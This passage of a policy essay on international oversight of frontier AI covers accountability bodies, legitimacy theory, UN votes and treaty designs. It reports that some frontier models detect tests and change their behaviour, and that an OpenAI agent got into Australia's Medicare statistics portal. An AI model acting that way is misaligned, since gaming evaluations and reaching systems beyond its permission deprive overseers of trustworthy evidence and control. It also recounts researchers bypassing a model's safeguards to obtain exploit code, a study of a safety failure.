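Kingsbury and his two colleagues observe that many international bodies do the work of a government agency, such as setting technical standards, grading countries and putting people on sanctions lists. In most democracies, administrative law governs how an agency does these things, but decisions that officials make together abroad often fall outside it. The three scholars call the rules and practices that fill this gap "global administrative law". In 2005 they described it as an embryonic field, not a single code.

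A frontier AI body could carry out the main duties without any court. Before changing the test for a dangerous capability, it would give notice by publishing a draft and let developers, hospitals and independent researchers comment. It would then give reasons for accepting or rejecting the main objections. Transparency would require it to release enough of its methods and results for others to check them. Someone who had not made the original decision would review it, with authority to send it back.

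Procedural duties have sometimes changed how a powerful government treats foreigners. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries whose fishing fleets did not protect sea turtles. They accepted the ban's aim but objected that American officials decided which countries were exempt without giving them a formal hearing, written reasons or an appeal. The United States improved the procedure and kept the ban, and in 2001 the judges upheld it.

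A fairer procedure had made the same ban lawful, so the exporting countries might reasonably have asked what they had gained. B. S. Chimni, an Indian scholar of international law, argued in *Co-option and Resistance* (2005) that powerful states and companies largely write the rules, and that good procedure can make unjust rules look fair. In a frontier AI body, a consultation on testing might attract forty submissions from developers and their lawyers and two from hospitals. The council could then adopt what the developers wanted and cite the consultation as proof that it had listened to everyone.

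Chimni also thought that weaker groups could use the same procedures to resist. Written reasons give them something to quote and disprove, and a powerful member would probably have acted even if it did not have to give reasons. This reply is persuasive only if someone outside the council can do something about a bad explanation. Three international organisations have set up complaints bodies that partly meet this condition, and these bodies have made decisions against powerful interests.

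### The World Bank Inspection Panel

The World Bank created its Inspection Panel in 1993, after an independent review criticised its support for a dam on India's Narmada river. The Panel has three members, who can never work for the Bank after their term. Any two or more people with a common interest can complain that a Bank project has harmed them, or probably will, because the Bank did not follow its own policies. They can also complain that the Bank failed to act, which matters because a body that decides by consensus will often fail by not acting.

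The Panel recommends whether to investigate a complaint, and the Bank's board, which represents governments, decides. After an investigation, the Panel reports its findings, the managers propose remedies, and the board decides whether to approve them. The Panel cannot order anything, and complainants cannot appeal. In its first 25 years the Panel received about 130 complaints and fully investigated roughly 35. Many of the others were ineligible, or the Bank dealt with the problem before an investigation began.

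Some complaints had large effects. In 2015 the Bank cancelled its funding for a road project in Uganda after villagers complained that construction workers had sexually abused local girls. It later tightened its rules for contractors. In 1999 a campaign group complained on behalf of people in the Chinese province of Qinghai, where the Bank was to help resettle about 58,000 poor farmers on land that Tibetan and Mongolian herders used. The Panel found that the Bank had broken several of its own policies. China withdrew its request for the loan in July 2000 and said it would pay for the resettlement itself.

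The Panel held the Bank to account but had no power over China. A similar panel could establish that a frontier AI body had approved a careless test, but could not stop the developer's government from relying on that test.

### The Ombudsperson for the Al-Qaida list

The Security Council set up its Ombudsperson in 2009, while Kadi was fighting in the European courts against the freeze on his assets. Any person or organisation on the UN's sanctions list for Islamic State and Al-Qaida can apply to the Ombudsperson for removal. People on other UN sanctions lists have to apply to an office called the Focal Point, which processes their requests. The Security Council strengthened the Focal Point's mandate in 2024, but the office still cannot make recommendations that take effect by default, as the Ombudsperson can.

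The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, interviews the applicant and reports to the sanctions committee on whether there is now enough information to provide a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. An applicant who once helped Al-Qaida can therefore be removed from the list by showing that he has broken with it, so a removal does not necessarily mean the original listing was a mistake.

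The committee consists of the 15 members of the Security Council and decides by consensus. At first, all 15 had to agree to a removal, so the government that had proposed a name could keep it on the list by objecting. In June 2011 the Security Council reversed the default, much as the WTO had done for panel reports. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions now end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all 15 members agree to keep them. Without that agreement, any one member can still have the question sent to the Security Council, and the sanctions continue while the Council decides.

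The change makes a recommended removal much more likely to go through. Suppose each of the 15 members has an independent 10% chance of opposing it. The old rule required all 15 to accept the removal, which would happen only about 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵). Under the new rule, a recommended removal would fail only if all 15 opposed it, which would almost never happen.

The Security Council probably chose this rule because it had to satisfy European judges without giving up the final decision. A recommendation that any government could block would not have satisfied the judges, and a binding decision would have let an official overrule the Council. Under the default rule, a government that wants to keep a name on the list must either convince 14 other governments or take the case to the Council and defend its position there. Neither route had overturned a recommendation in the office's first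 decade. The protection is weakest against the five permanent members, which could try to use their veto if a case reached the Council.

By September 2024 the committee had decided 102 cases, granting 71 requests and denying 31 (United Nations, 2024). The removals covered 66 individuals and 28 organisations. Applicants succeeded in 57 of the first 74 cases, or 77% (United Nations, 2018), but in only 14 of the next 28. One plausible reason is that people whom governments had listed on weak evidence after the 2001 attacks applied first.

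The Ombudsperson cannot force a government to hand over intelligence. The office also depends on the Security Council for its existence. Its current mandate ends in June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*. The Ombudsperson has told governments that the office needs more independence.

### Interpol's Commission for the Control of Files

Interpol circulates red notices, which ask police forces worldwide to find a wanted person and, where their law allows, arrest them for extradition. Some governments use these notices to pursue political opponents, although Interpol's constitution bans the organization from political activity. Anyone who believes Interpol holds data about them can apply free of charge to its Commission for the Control of Files to see the data or have it corrected or deleted.

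The Commission has the strongest powers of the three bodies, because its decisions bind Interpol. It can order Interpol to delete a notice, but it can't order a government to withdraw an arrest warrant. It has recently received well over a thousand requests a year, many of them only for access to data. When it rules on a request for deletion, it finds that the data broke Interpol's rules in roughly half of cases or more.

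Interpol can cancel a red notice too late to help the person it names. Morocco arrested Idris Hasan, a Uyghur activist, in July 2021 on a red notice that China had requested. Interpol cancelled the notice the following month, but a Moroccan court still approved his extradition, and Morocco held him until early 2025. Likewise, if a frontier AI body withdrew a mistaken warning about a model, several governments could still keep their bans.

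A government can ask the Commission not to show evidence to the applicant, but it has to justify the request. If it gives no good reason, the Commission still withholds the evidence but can take the missing justification into account when it decides. This rule is useful because it lets governments protect real secrets, but they risk weakening their case if they claim secrecy too freely.

### Complaints about frontier AI

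An intergovernmental body normally accepts complaints only from its members, so a developer or user would lack standing, the right to bring one. The founders could give standing to any developer named in a decision, and to any two people or organisations that have suffered a specific loss. They could also require complainants to identify the rule that the body allegedly broke, as the World Bank does. This would exclude general complaints about AI, which the body could not handle anyway.

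Evidence would often be secret because a government had classified it or a developer treated it as commercial property. McKee and his co-authors propose that AI companies should be able to keep the content of a decision record secret, but never its existence. An international body could follow the same rule by publishing the date, subject and legal basis of every decision, along with the reason for withholding the rest, so that a complainant would at least know what to challenge.

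Disclosure does not always solve the problem. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) contrasts frontier models with COMPAS, a statistical tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Trade secrecy hides how COMPAS works, so its owner could open it to scrutiny by publishing the method. But some recent frontier models can detect a test and change their behaviour, so even an evaluator with full access to such a model and its training records might not know how it would behave outside the test. A reviewer should ask how the evaluators tried to rule out this change in behaviour and whether another team got the same result.

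Evaluators also depend on developers for access to the models. An evaluator who expects to lose that access after a harsh report has a reason to soften it. In September 2026, Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's, and OpenAI promised to do the same, but either company could withdraw its promise. Governments could make access a condition of a developer's licence and let the international body choose the evaluators. As McKee and his co-authors point out, evaluators can currently warn a developer but cannot stop it, so someone with authority over the developer would still have to act on the evaluators' findings.

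### The shutdown of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted partners working on cyber defence. At 5.21 pm in Washington on 12 June, Anthropic received the directive that led to the 18-day shutdown. The US Commerce Department issued it using export controls, Kahn (2026) reports. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

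The letter did not give specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). At that point the company had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

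Anthropic says that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code, including its own smaller Haiku 4.5. If so, the case for singling out Fable and Mythos was weak. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government may have had other evidence. An independent reviewer with the right security clearance could have read the Amazon report, repeated the comparison and asked the government what else it knew, perhaps in only a few days.

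With clear reasons, Anthropic would also have known what to fix. It eventually trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company and the government had no agreed standard for how serious a bypass must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass by how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Such a scale would be useful, but the companies drafting it would be assessed under it, so governments and independent researchers should help to set it.

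The controls ended through negotiation. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, wrote that his government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies got Mythos back on or around 26 June, before any foreign users did. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and a share of its computing power for testing and research. These may be sensible safety measures, but without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether they were also a condition for ending the controls.

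A lawsuit would have been difficult. In 2018 Congress exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary law on public comment and judicial review, although a company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, which Bove describes as a reason to avoid open hostility with the administration. It could still put its case directly to senior officials, while a foreign hospital that used Fable had no comparable way to be heard. OpenAI's users had even less to challenge. DW reports that the government only asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and a request is not a formal decision that a reviewer can overturn.

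An international reviewer could not have lifted the American order, but could have told other governments whether the evidence supported it. If a frontier AI body itself recommended restricting access to a model, it would need a faster complaints procedure than those of the three existing complaints bodies. Interpol's Commission has nine months to decide on a deletion request, whereas Fable was available again in less than three weeks. The body could let an emergency recommendation expire after ten days unless an independent reviewer who had seen the evidence confirmed it. If the reviewer later advised restoring access, the advice could take effect unless every member rejected it.

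That default is reasonable for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can switch it off again if the reviewer was wrong. It would be dangerous for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish, because nobody can recall the copies. In that case, the suspension should last until the review is complete.

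## Legitimacy: who has reason to accept the body's authority

An independent reviewer can correct the body's mistakes, but a government advised to suspend a model may still ask why it should listen to the body at all. No court can compel the government to comply, so its response will depend partly on whether its officials and voters think the body is entitled to give such advice.

### The right to rule and the belief in it

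A body has normative legitimacy if it has the right to make rules, and sociological legitimacy if the people affected believe it has that right. It can have one without the other. A frontier AI body with sound tests and fair rules might lose public support after a president attacked it on television. One that quietly protected its members' companies might stay popular for years.

A body can be accountable to the governments that created it without giving other countries a reason to accept its authority. Suppose five governments with frontier AI developers set up a body whose director publishes her reasons and loses her job if she breaks the rules. She would be fully accountable to those five governments, but this would not explain why Kenya should apply the body's standards.

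*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, 2006) says an institution has the right to rule if it is morally justified in making rules and trying to get people to follow them, and if those people have a reason to comply that doesn't depend on agreeing with each rule. For example, a regulator who wanted a slightly higher testing threshold would still have reason to apply the agreed one. A body without a court needs its members to have this kind of reason more than most bodies do, because they will often disagree with it and it cannot force them to comply.

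### Participation, procedure and results

Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy in *Governing in Europe* (1999). Input legitimacy comes from people taking part in decisions, usually through elections, and output legitimacy comes from solving their problems. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the officials who turn input into output are honest, competent and open.

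Schmidt argued that participation and results can partly make up for each other. Voters may put up with poor results from a government they chose, and most people accept an unelected central bank as long as prices are stable. Good procedure cannot make up for a policy being both unwanted and ineffective, though corruption or secrecy can discredit even a policy that is popular and works.

A frontier AI body would struggle to earn legitimacy through results. The World Health Organization could point to the end of smallpox, but few people would notice an AI accident that the body had prevented, and they would notice delays it caused, such as a hospital waiting three months for a model. Elections would add little legitimacy, because few voters choose a government for its AI diplomacy and their views would reach the council only through a minister and a diplomat. The body would therefore depend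 heavily on good procedure and on small results it can demonstrate, such as quick incident warnings and tests that other laboratories can repeat.

### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Buchanan and Keohane wanted a standard of legitimacy that people with different ideas of justice could share. They argued that if everyone withheld support until an institution was fully just, nobody would get the benefits of an imperfect one, so they chose a standard that requires less than full justice.

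"The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions" sets a standard of minimal moral acceptability: an institution must not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating basic human rights. A frontier AI body would fail this test if it kept passing incident data to a member that used them to track down dissidents.

The institution must also provide a comparative benefit, meaning that it does more good than the feasible alternatives. The relevant alternative to a frontier AI body is national regulators and safety institutes that already cooperate, which is harder to improve on than no oversight.

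Institutional integrity means that an institution's conduct broadly matches its stated procedures and goals. The UN's Oil-for-Food programme fell short of this standard. It let Iraq sell oil under sanctions to buy food and medicine, but an inquiry found in 2005 that Iraq had collected about $1.8 billion in illegal payments from companies. A frontier AI body that promised independent testing and then let developers edit the reports would also lack institutional integrity.

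Outsiders need facts to judge whether an institution meets these conditions, so Buchanan and Keohane require it to provide reliable information in a form that journalists, researchers and campaigners can use. It must also let them challenge its goals as well as its performance. Comparative benefit is probably the hardest condition to check in frontier AI, because much of the evidence would be secret. The body could at least publish how many of its warnings concerned problems that national institutes had missed.

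For Buchanan and Keohane, an institution that meets more of their conditions has a stronger claim to support, but they don't say how much weight each condition carries. An American official could say that a frontier AI body fails on comparative benefit because it would delay useful medicines, and a Kenyan official could say that it passes because the alternative is to have no influence. Chimni might add that a low standard allows an unfair body to pass. Buchanan and Keohane answer that a body open to criticism can raise its own standards over time, but this is plausible only if its most powerful members allow it to.

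### Whether the consent of states is enough

Buchanan and Keohane think the agreement of states is an inadequate basis for an international body's legitimacy. A simpler view is that it is sufficient, because states create these bodies by agreement. This view fits a consensus body especially well, because members can object to each decision and not only to the founding treaty. It also has a practical advantage, since governments rarely carry out rules they have rejected.

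A weak state's consent to join the body does not show that the terms are fair, because weak states often have little choice. If the United States and China gave only members access to their models, Togo could hardly refuse to join. Steinberg described the same pressure in the trade talks that created the WTO. A defender of state consent could reply that a state under this pressure still chooses to join, just as somebody chooses to take a badly paid job because she needs the money. But she might accept the job even if its terms were unfair, and a weak state might join for the same reason.

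Another difficulty is that many governments do not answer to their citizens. The North Korean government's agreement to something, for example, gives no reason to think that North Koreans agree to it. Buchanan and Keohane therefore presume that an institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states to be legitimate, although they do not consider that consent sufficient. This standard is hard to apply to frontier AI. If every democracy has to consent, the United States can deny any body legitimacy by staying out. If the consent of most democracies is enough, somebody has to decide which countries count as democracies, and China would not accept the decision.

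State consent also leaves out people whose governments are not members or whose governments ignore them. The foreign users who lost access to two Anthropic models in June had no vote in the country that gave the order.

In practice, only an agreement among states can create the body, but that agreement gives people outside it much less reason to accept the body's authority. An elected world assembly would give those people a vote, though no government is seriously proposing one for AI.

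### What makes people trust international organisations

In *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations* (2019), Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg used a survey experiment in four countries in different parts of the world to test what the public cares about in such organisations. Respondents read descriptions of how organisations worked and what they achieved, then rated the organisations. The descriptions varied at random, so differences in ratings between the groups came from the descriptions and not from respondents' earlier opinions.

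Both procedure and performance affected people's confidence, so a body cannot safely neglect either. The range of qualities that mattered was widest for organisations dealing with the economy, narrower for those dealing with security, and narrowest for those dealing with climate change. Frontier AI concerns both the economy and security, so it is hard to say which result applies.

For *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations* (2021), Dellmuth and Tallberg surveyed almost 10,000 people in Germany, Britain and the United States to study how praise and criticism affect views of five international organisations. Messages from national governments and civil society groups changed people's views more than messages from the organisations themselves, and criticism had more effect than praise. If this also holds for AI, criticism from the White House could damage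 a frontier AI body's standing in America more than the body's own statements could repair it.

Participants in these experiments gave their opinions shortly after reading a few sentences. The effects may fade, and a change in opinion may not change what a government does. People who trust their own national institutions also tend to trust international ones, so a well-designed body might still not win over people who distrust politics in general.

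*Citizens, Elites, and the Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022) compares the views of leading figures in politics, business, the media and other fields with those of ordinary citizens in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States. The leading figures generally had more confidence in international organisations than ordinary citizens did, so diplomats who negotiate a frontier AI treaty could easily overestimate how welcome it will be at home.

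### The American and Chinese positions

On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that Altman told the council that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone and that accountable governments had to shape them. The American and Chinese governments disagreed about where governments should do this.

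Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence". He argued that Americans' elected representatives would legislate for them, and told other governments to do the same for their own people (News, *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'*, 2026). In Scharpf's terms, this is an argument from input legitimacy, because American voters can remove a president who regulates AI badly but not a UN council.

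The United States had made a related argument in February, when it voted against appointing the UN's Scientific Panel on AI. Its delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said that the United States would not hand authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the experts had been chosen opaquely, Shorouk News reports. Only Paraguay also voted no. But concern about who sits on such bodies is not only an American excuse. Ukraine abstained, and its delegate objected that an expert nominated by Russia had close ties to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

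The weakness of the American argument is that national elections give foreigners no say. When OpenAI's agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, Australians could not vote for the government with jurisdiction over the company, and Australian rules on AI products would not have covered a system still in testing.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called AI "a shared asset for all humanity" that should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" and said that large technology companies should accept legal regulation and public oversight, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He wanted the UN to be the main channel for global AI governance, with more say for developing countries and a framework based on broad consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese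 report of the speech. He again argued for the UN's role on 24 November, adding that countries should avoid "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

This argument is also about participation, but by governments rather than voters. Its strength is that it includes countries that will live with the technology but not build it. But a larger role for developing countries would not give their citizens, or China's, more say at home. A framework that requires broad consensus would also let China block anything it disliked. The reports of Fu's speeches include no offer to open Chinese laboratories to inspectors.

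The two positions allow narrow cooperation. Kratsios said his government was committed to diplomacy on emerging technology, and later that week it agreed with China on the AI incident channel. But neither government seems ready to let other states decide what its companies may build.

### The vote in November

The General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue by consensus in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, asked for the "full inclusion of developing countries" in AI governance. It also warned that the group's flexibility did not mean it was giving up its priorities. The consensus in the General Assembly had ended by November 2026.

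Russia proposed a resolution supporting the panel and the dialogue and affirming the UN's role in discussing non-military AI. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. The UN's press release gives 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), while Russian media such as CNews give 42. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

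| Way of counting the 79 votes in favour | Share |
|---|---|
| Of the 136 votes for or against | 58% |
| Of all 193 UN members | 41% |

A simple majority was enough in the committee. Under a two-thirds rule like WAICO's, the draft would have needed 91 of those 136 votes and would have failed. But how much support it had depends partly on whether one counts states or people. Brazil, India and China all voted in favour, and those three countries alone have more than a third of the world's population.

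Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that Western countries disliked the parts of the draft on sharing technology and preventing a few companies and states from monopolising AI. The opponents gave other reasons. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that the sponsors were trying to influence a separate UN digital process before the substantive discussions took place. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.

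The result does not show that 57 countries oppose international oversight of AI. Norway, Canada and Australia opposed the draft, although their leaders had called in September for an institution to oversee frontier models. Some governments that voted yes also had reservations. Mexico, for instance, asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. Recorded votes were also normal that day. The committee held them on 12 of its 13 texts, including a resolution on sand and dust storms. The close result is still a warning that governments can agree that a body should exist and then disagree over who speaks for it.

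### The 118 countries outside

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the report of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. It found that the G7 countries had taken part in all seven, while 118 countries, most of them in the global South, had taken part in none.

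That count is still correct for those seven initiatives at that time, but it no longer describes AI diplomacy as a whole. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue in July 2026. If all of them were UN members, only 30 members were absent, so at least 88 of the 118 attended. Several African and Asian countries have also signed the WAICO treaty. The Center on International Cooperation notes that 128 of 194 speeches in the General Assembly's September debate mentioned AI, compared with only five speeches four years earlier.

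Most of this new participation is in forums that cannot restrain a developer. The network of national institutes, which comes closest to testing frontier models, had one African founding member and none from Latin America. Even attending meetings can be difficult for poorer countries. EconoTimes reports that Zambia abstained in November because nobody had secured the money for them to take part meaningfully in the second Global Dialogue. If a founding treaty gave every state a seat but did not fund travel or technical staff, many seats would be empty.

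### A small club or universal membership

States with frontier developers could set up a small club, or the UN could set up a body open to all states. A club should usually decide faster. A former OECD official, writing in IPS Journal, points out that governments moved quickly to create the International Energy Agency after the oil shock of the 1970s and the Financial Action Task Force in 1989. She would start by defining what an AI body needs to do, then give it the expertise and money to do it.

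Both of those bodies began with a few countries that broadly wanted the same thing. The oil importers that founded the energy agency were preparing for another supply crisis, which would hurt them all. A club that included the United States and China would also be small, but its members would be rivals. The official also notes that banking supervisors cooperate well in the Basel Committee because they have similar jobs, whereas few countries have an AI ministry, let alone one that can investigate companies.

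Secrets are easier to share in a small group. A government might show five others a method of attack that a model had discovered, but it would not circulate the method to all 193 UN members. An AI accident, however, could have victims anywhere, and a small group that received reports only from its members could miss the first signs of a problem elsewhere. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, suggested to Stokel-Walker that international action might be achievable on detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them.

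The body also needs consent from different countries for different tasks. Only the host governments can stop a training run, so a club that includes them has the agreement it most needs. But importing countries have to apply any rules on how people use the models, and they may ignore standards they had no part in writing. Universal membership would let them help write the standards, though even the UN does not include Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

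The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a useful precedent for a club of countries that control a dangerous technology. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 after using foreign civilian technology to make the plutonium. The following year, seven supplier countries began meeting in London to agree on export rules. They included the United States and the Soviet Union, which could cooperate despite the Cold War because both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The group has no founding treaty or court, and it decides by consensus.

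Many developing countries complained that the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group were deciding among themselves who could have civilian nuclear technology. Their complaint gained force in 2008, when the group exempted India from its main condition for exports after heavy American lobbying. The group has since admitted other countries but not India, largely because China objects. The founders of an AI club could face the same charge if they restricted exports of chips or models in the name of safety while their own companies kept selling to friendly countries.

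Some designs divide authority between experts and governments. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a committee of 15 to 20 experts without direct ties to governments or industry, and a council of 40 states that would try to approve the committee's annual report by consensus. If that failed, two-thirds of the council could approve it, and states that disagreed could add footnotes. If all 40 voted, 27 governments, about one in seven UN members, could approve the report on behalf of all 193. The General Assembly created the panel without such a council, which kept governments further from the science but gave them less reason to feel bound by the panel's findings.

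A frontier AI body will probably have to restrict membership at first for work that involves secret evidence or unreleased models, because the host governments will not share these with everyone. It could still accept incident reports from any country, publish its standards in draft, and pay for experts from poorer states to comment on them. The treaty should also set conditions for joining, such as running a competent testing institute and protecting secrets, and admit any country that meets them without a vote. If admission required consensus among existing members, a single rival could keep a qualified country out for years, as China has kept India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

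## Proposed designs for a frontier AI body, tested on three cases

The leaders who called for an international institution in September left its design to later negotiation, but researchers have published several designs. Some would set conditions for membership, and a country that failed to meet them would lose access to markets or chips. Others would directly limit the training of AI models.

### Certification, markets and chips

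Trager and colleagues propose a certification scheme in which an International AI Organization would audit how well each country oversees its developers. Other countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

A country might have to write these bans into its own law to keep its certificate. A government that wanted to spare an ally would then have to break or repeal that law and risk losing its certificate too. This avoids the common problem of governments having to agree each time they impose sanctions.

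The difficulty then lies in deciding whether a country keeps its certificate. If renewal required unanimity, one rival could ruin a country's trade with a veto, while if withdrawal required it, an offender could veto the loss of its own certificate indefinitely. Trager and his co-authors list weighted votes, permanent board seats and consensus as ways to give powerful states more influence. They also want the board to include technical experts, civil society and countries without frontier developers.

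Their model is partly civil aviation. ICAO audits how governments supervise their airlines, and national regulators decide what to do about the results. In 2021, for example, the American regulator decided that Mexico's supervision fell short of ICAO standards and stopped Mexican airlines from adding routes to the United States for more than two years. Importers can also act against a powerful country. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and the European Union did so the next day, while the American regulator still considered it safe. The United States grounded it on 13 March.

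An aircraft is easier to identify at a border than a product designed with uncertified AI. A ban would work fairly well against direct access to a model, but customs officers could not tell whether an engineer had used that model to design a car.

Belfield relies on access to chips instead. He proposes an International AI Agency that would grow out of the existing network of safety institutes, check whether national rules meet agreed safeguards, and eventually audit data centres. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only countries whose rules the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. Each chip would have a unique identity in a register, and random audits would check that it was where its owner claimed.

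Withholding chips is a strong sanction against a country that has to import them, but a weak one against the United States, whose companies design most of the best chips. An offender would also keep the chips it already had. China could reasonably suspect that the agreement was meant to hold it back, since the agreement would build on existing American export controls. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together, and puts agreements with adversaries last in that plan. A ban on sales in large foreign markets would be more even-handed, because it could hurt American developers too.

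### Treaties that limit training

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty that sets a threshold for the computing power used in training. National AI safety institutes would examine each model above the threshold during development, with access to its inner workings. The developer would have to convince them that the risk was acceptable. If it could not, its government would have to ensure that the developer paused. The institutes would also set the threshold and revise it as the technology changed.

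These recommendations include no procedure for handling disagreements between institutes, which could easily happen. Scholefield and her co-authors cite a warning by Ziosi and others that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. The American institute might then be the only one with full evidence about an American model, and the others would have to rely on its findings.

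The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has made a much stricter proposal. This American group expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks) to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted most of a treaty, including its voting rules. They accept that governments do not yet have the will to adopt it.

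The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a facility open to monitoring.

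Working at full speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² calculations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use at first. But Scher and his co-authors cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could get the same result after three years with one twenty-seventh of the computing. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training.

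An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It would act by consensus, and either country could veto decisions by the technical staff. A disagreement would stop a training run, which both inspectors must approve, but it would also stop a challenge inspection, which both governments must approve. The articles on the Council, inspections and disputes do not exclude a member from decisions about itself, so the United States could block an inspection of an American laboratory, while France, which would initially have no seat, could not block one of a French laboratory.

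The draft also lets any member sabotage, seize or, as a last resort, bomb facilities where it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. The other members promise not to retaliate. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but if the United States had destroyed a harmless data centre in Brazil, it could veto a finding against itself. The clause probably would not make such an attack lawful either, because the UN Charter overrides other treaties and few international lawyers would accept that training an AI model counts as an armed attack.

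Finke assumes a similar limit on computing and considers how it should end. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and disruption to society. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A lasting disagreement would therefore remove the limit, whereas under the draft by Scher and his co-authors it would keep the limit in place. Finke acknowledges that developers who expect a limit to expire may spend the time preparing to train larger models.

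In the table, "none" means that the proposed terms contain no such rule. A dash means that the proposal's summary does not mention one.

| | Certification of countries | AI agency and chips agreement | Conditional safety treaty | Ban on superintelligence | Five-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | States, perhaps a small group at first | States; allies' institutes first | States, including the US and China | As many states as possible, led by the US and China | Assumes NATO members and China |
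| Decision rule | Several options | — | None | Consensus of the Executive Council | Parties agree on how to relax the limit |
| Binding force | Through national law | Through national law | Treaty duty to pause unsafe models | Treaty bans on training and research | Treaty limit on training |
| Verification | Audits of national oversight | Monitoring, data centre audits, chip register | Model audits, chip tracking, inspections | Inspectors at chip sites, intelligence, challenge inspections | None of its own |
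| Penalty | Loss of markets, possibly chips | Loss of chip imports | None | Loss of hardware, sanctions, sabotage or force | Mainly damage to reputation |
| Dispute clause | — | — | None | Consultation, then the Council | None |
| Review of the body's own acts | — | — | None | By the Council only | None, but parties must approve its conditions |
| Withdrawal | — | — | None | 12 months' notice; large chip clusters surrendered or disabled | 4 months' notice, for extraordinary events |

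None of the five designs includes an outside reviewer in the terms compared here. The proposed ban on superintelligence has the most detailed rules, and they give the two governments with the most to hide the final say over whether inspections happen.

### Leaving the agreement

A member that thinks the body has exceeded its powers but has no court to turn to can threaten to leave. The threat can make the body more careful, but mainly when it comes from a country the other members need, as the American threat to leave the OSCE did.

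If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the general law of treaties makes leaving difficult. A state normally needs the consent of all the other parties or evidence that they meant to allow withdrawal. It can also rely on a fundamental change that nobody foresaw, but only in narrow circumstances. Finke suggests this might apply if a country outside the agreement got a realistic chance of overtaking the members in AI.

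Most arms control treaties have a clause that mainly covers what happens when one country wants to leave early. Finke surveyed treaties on weapons and the environment and found none with specific conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose.

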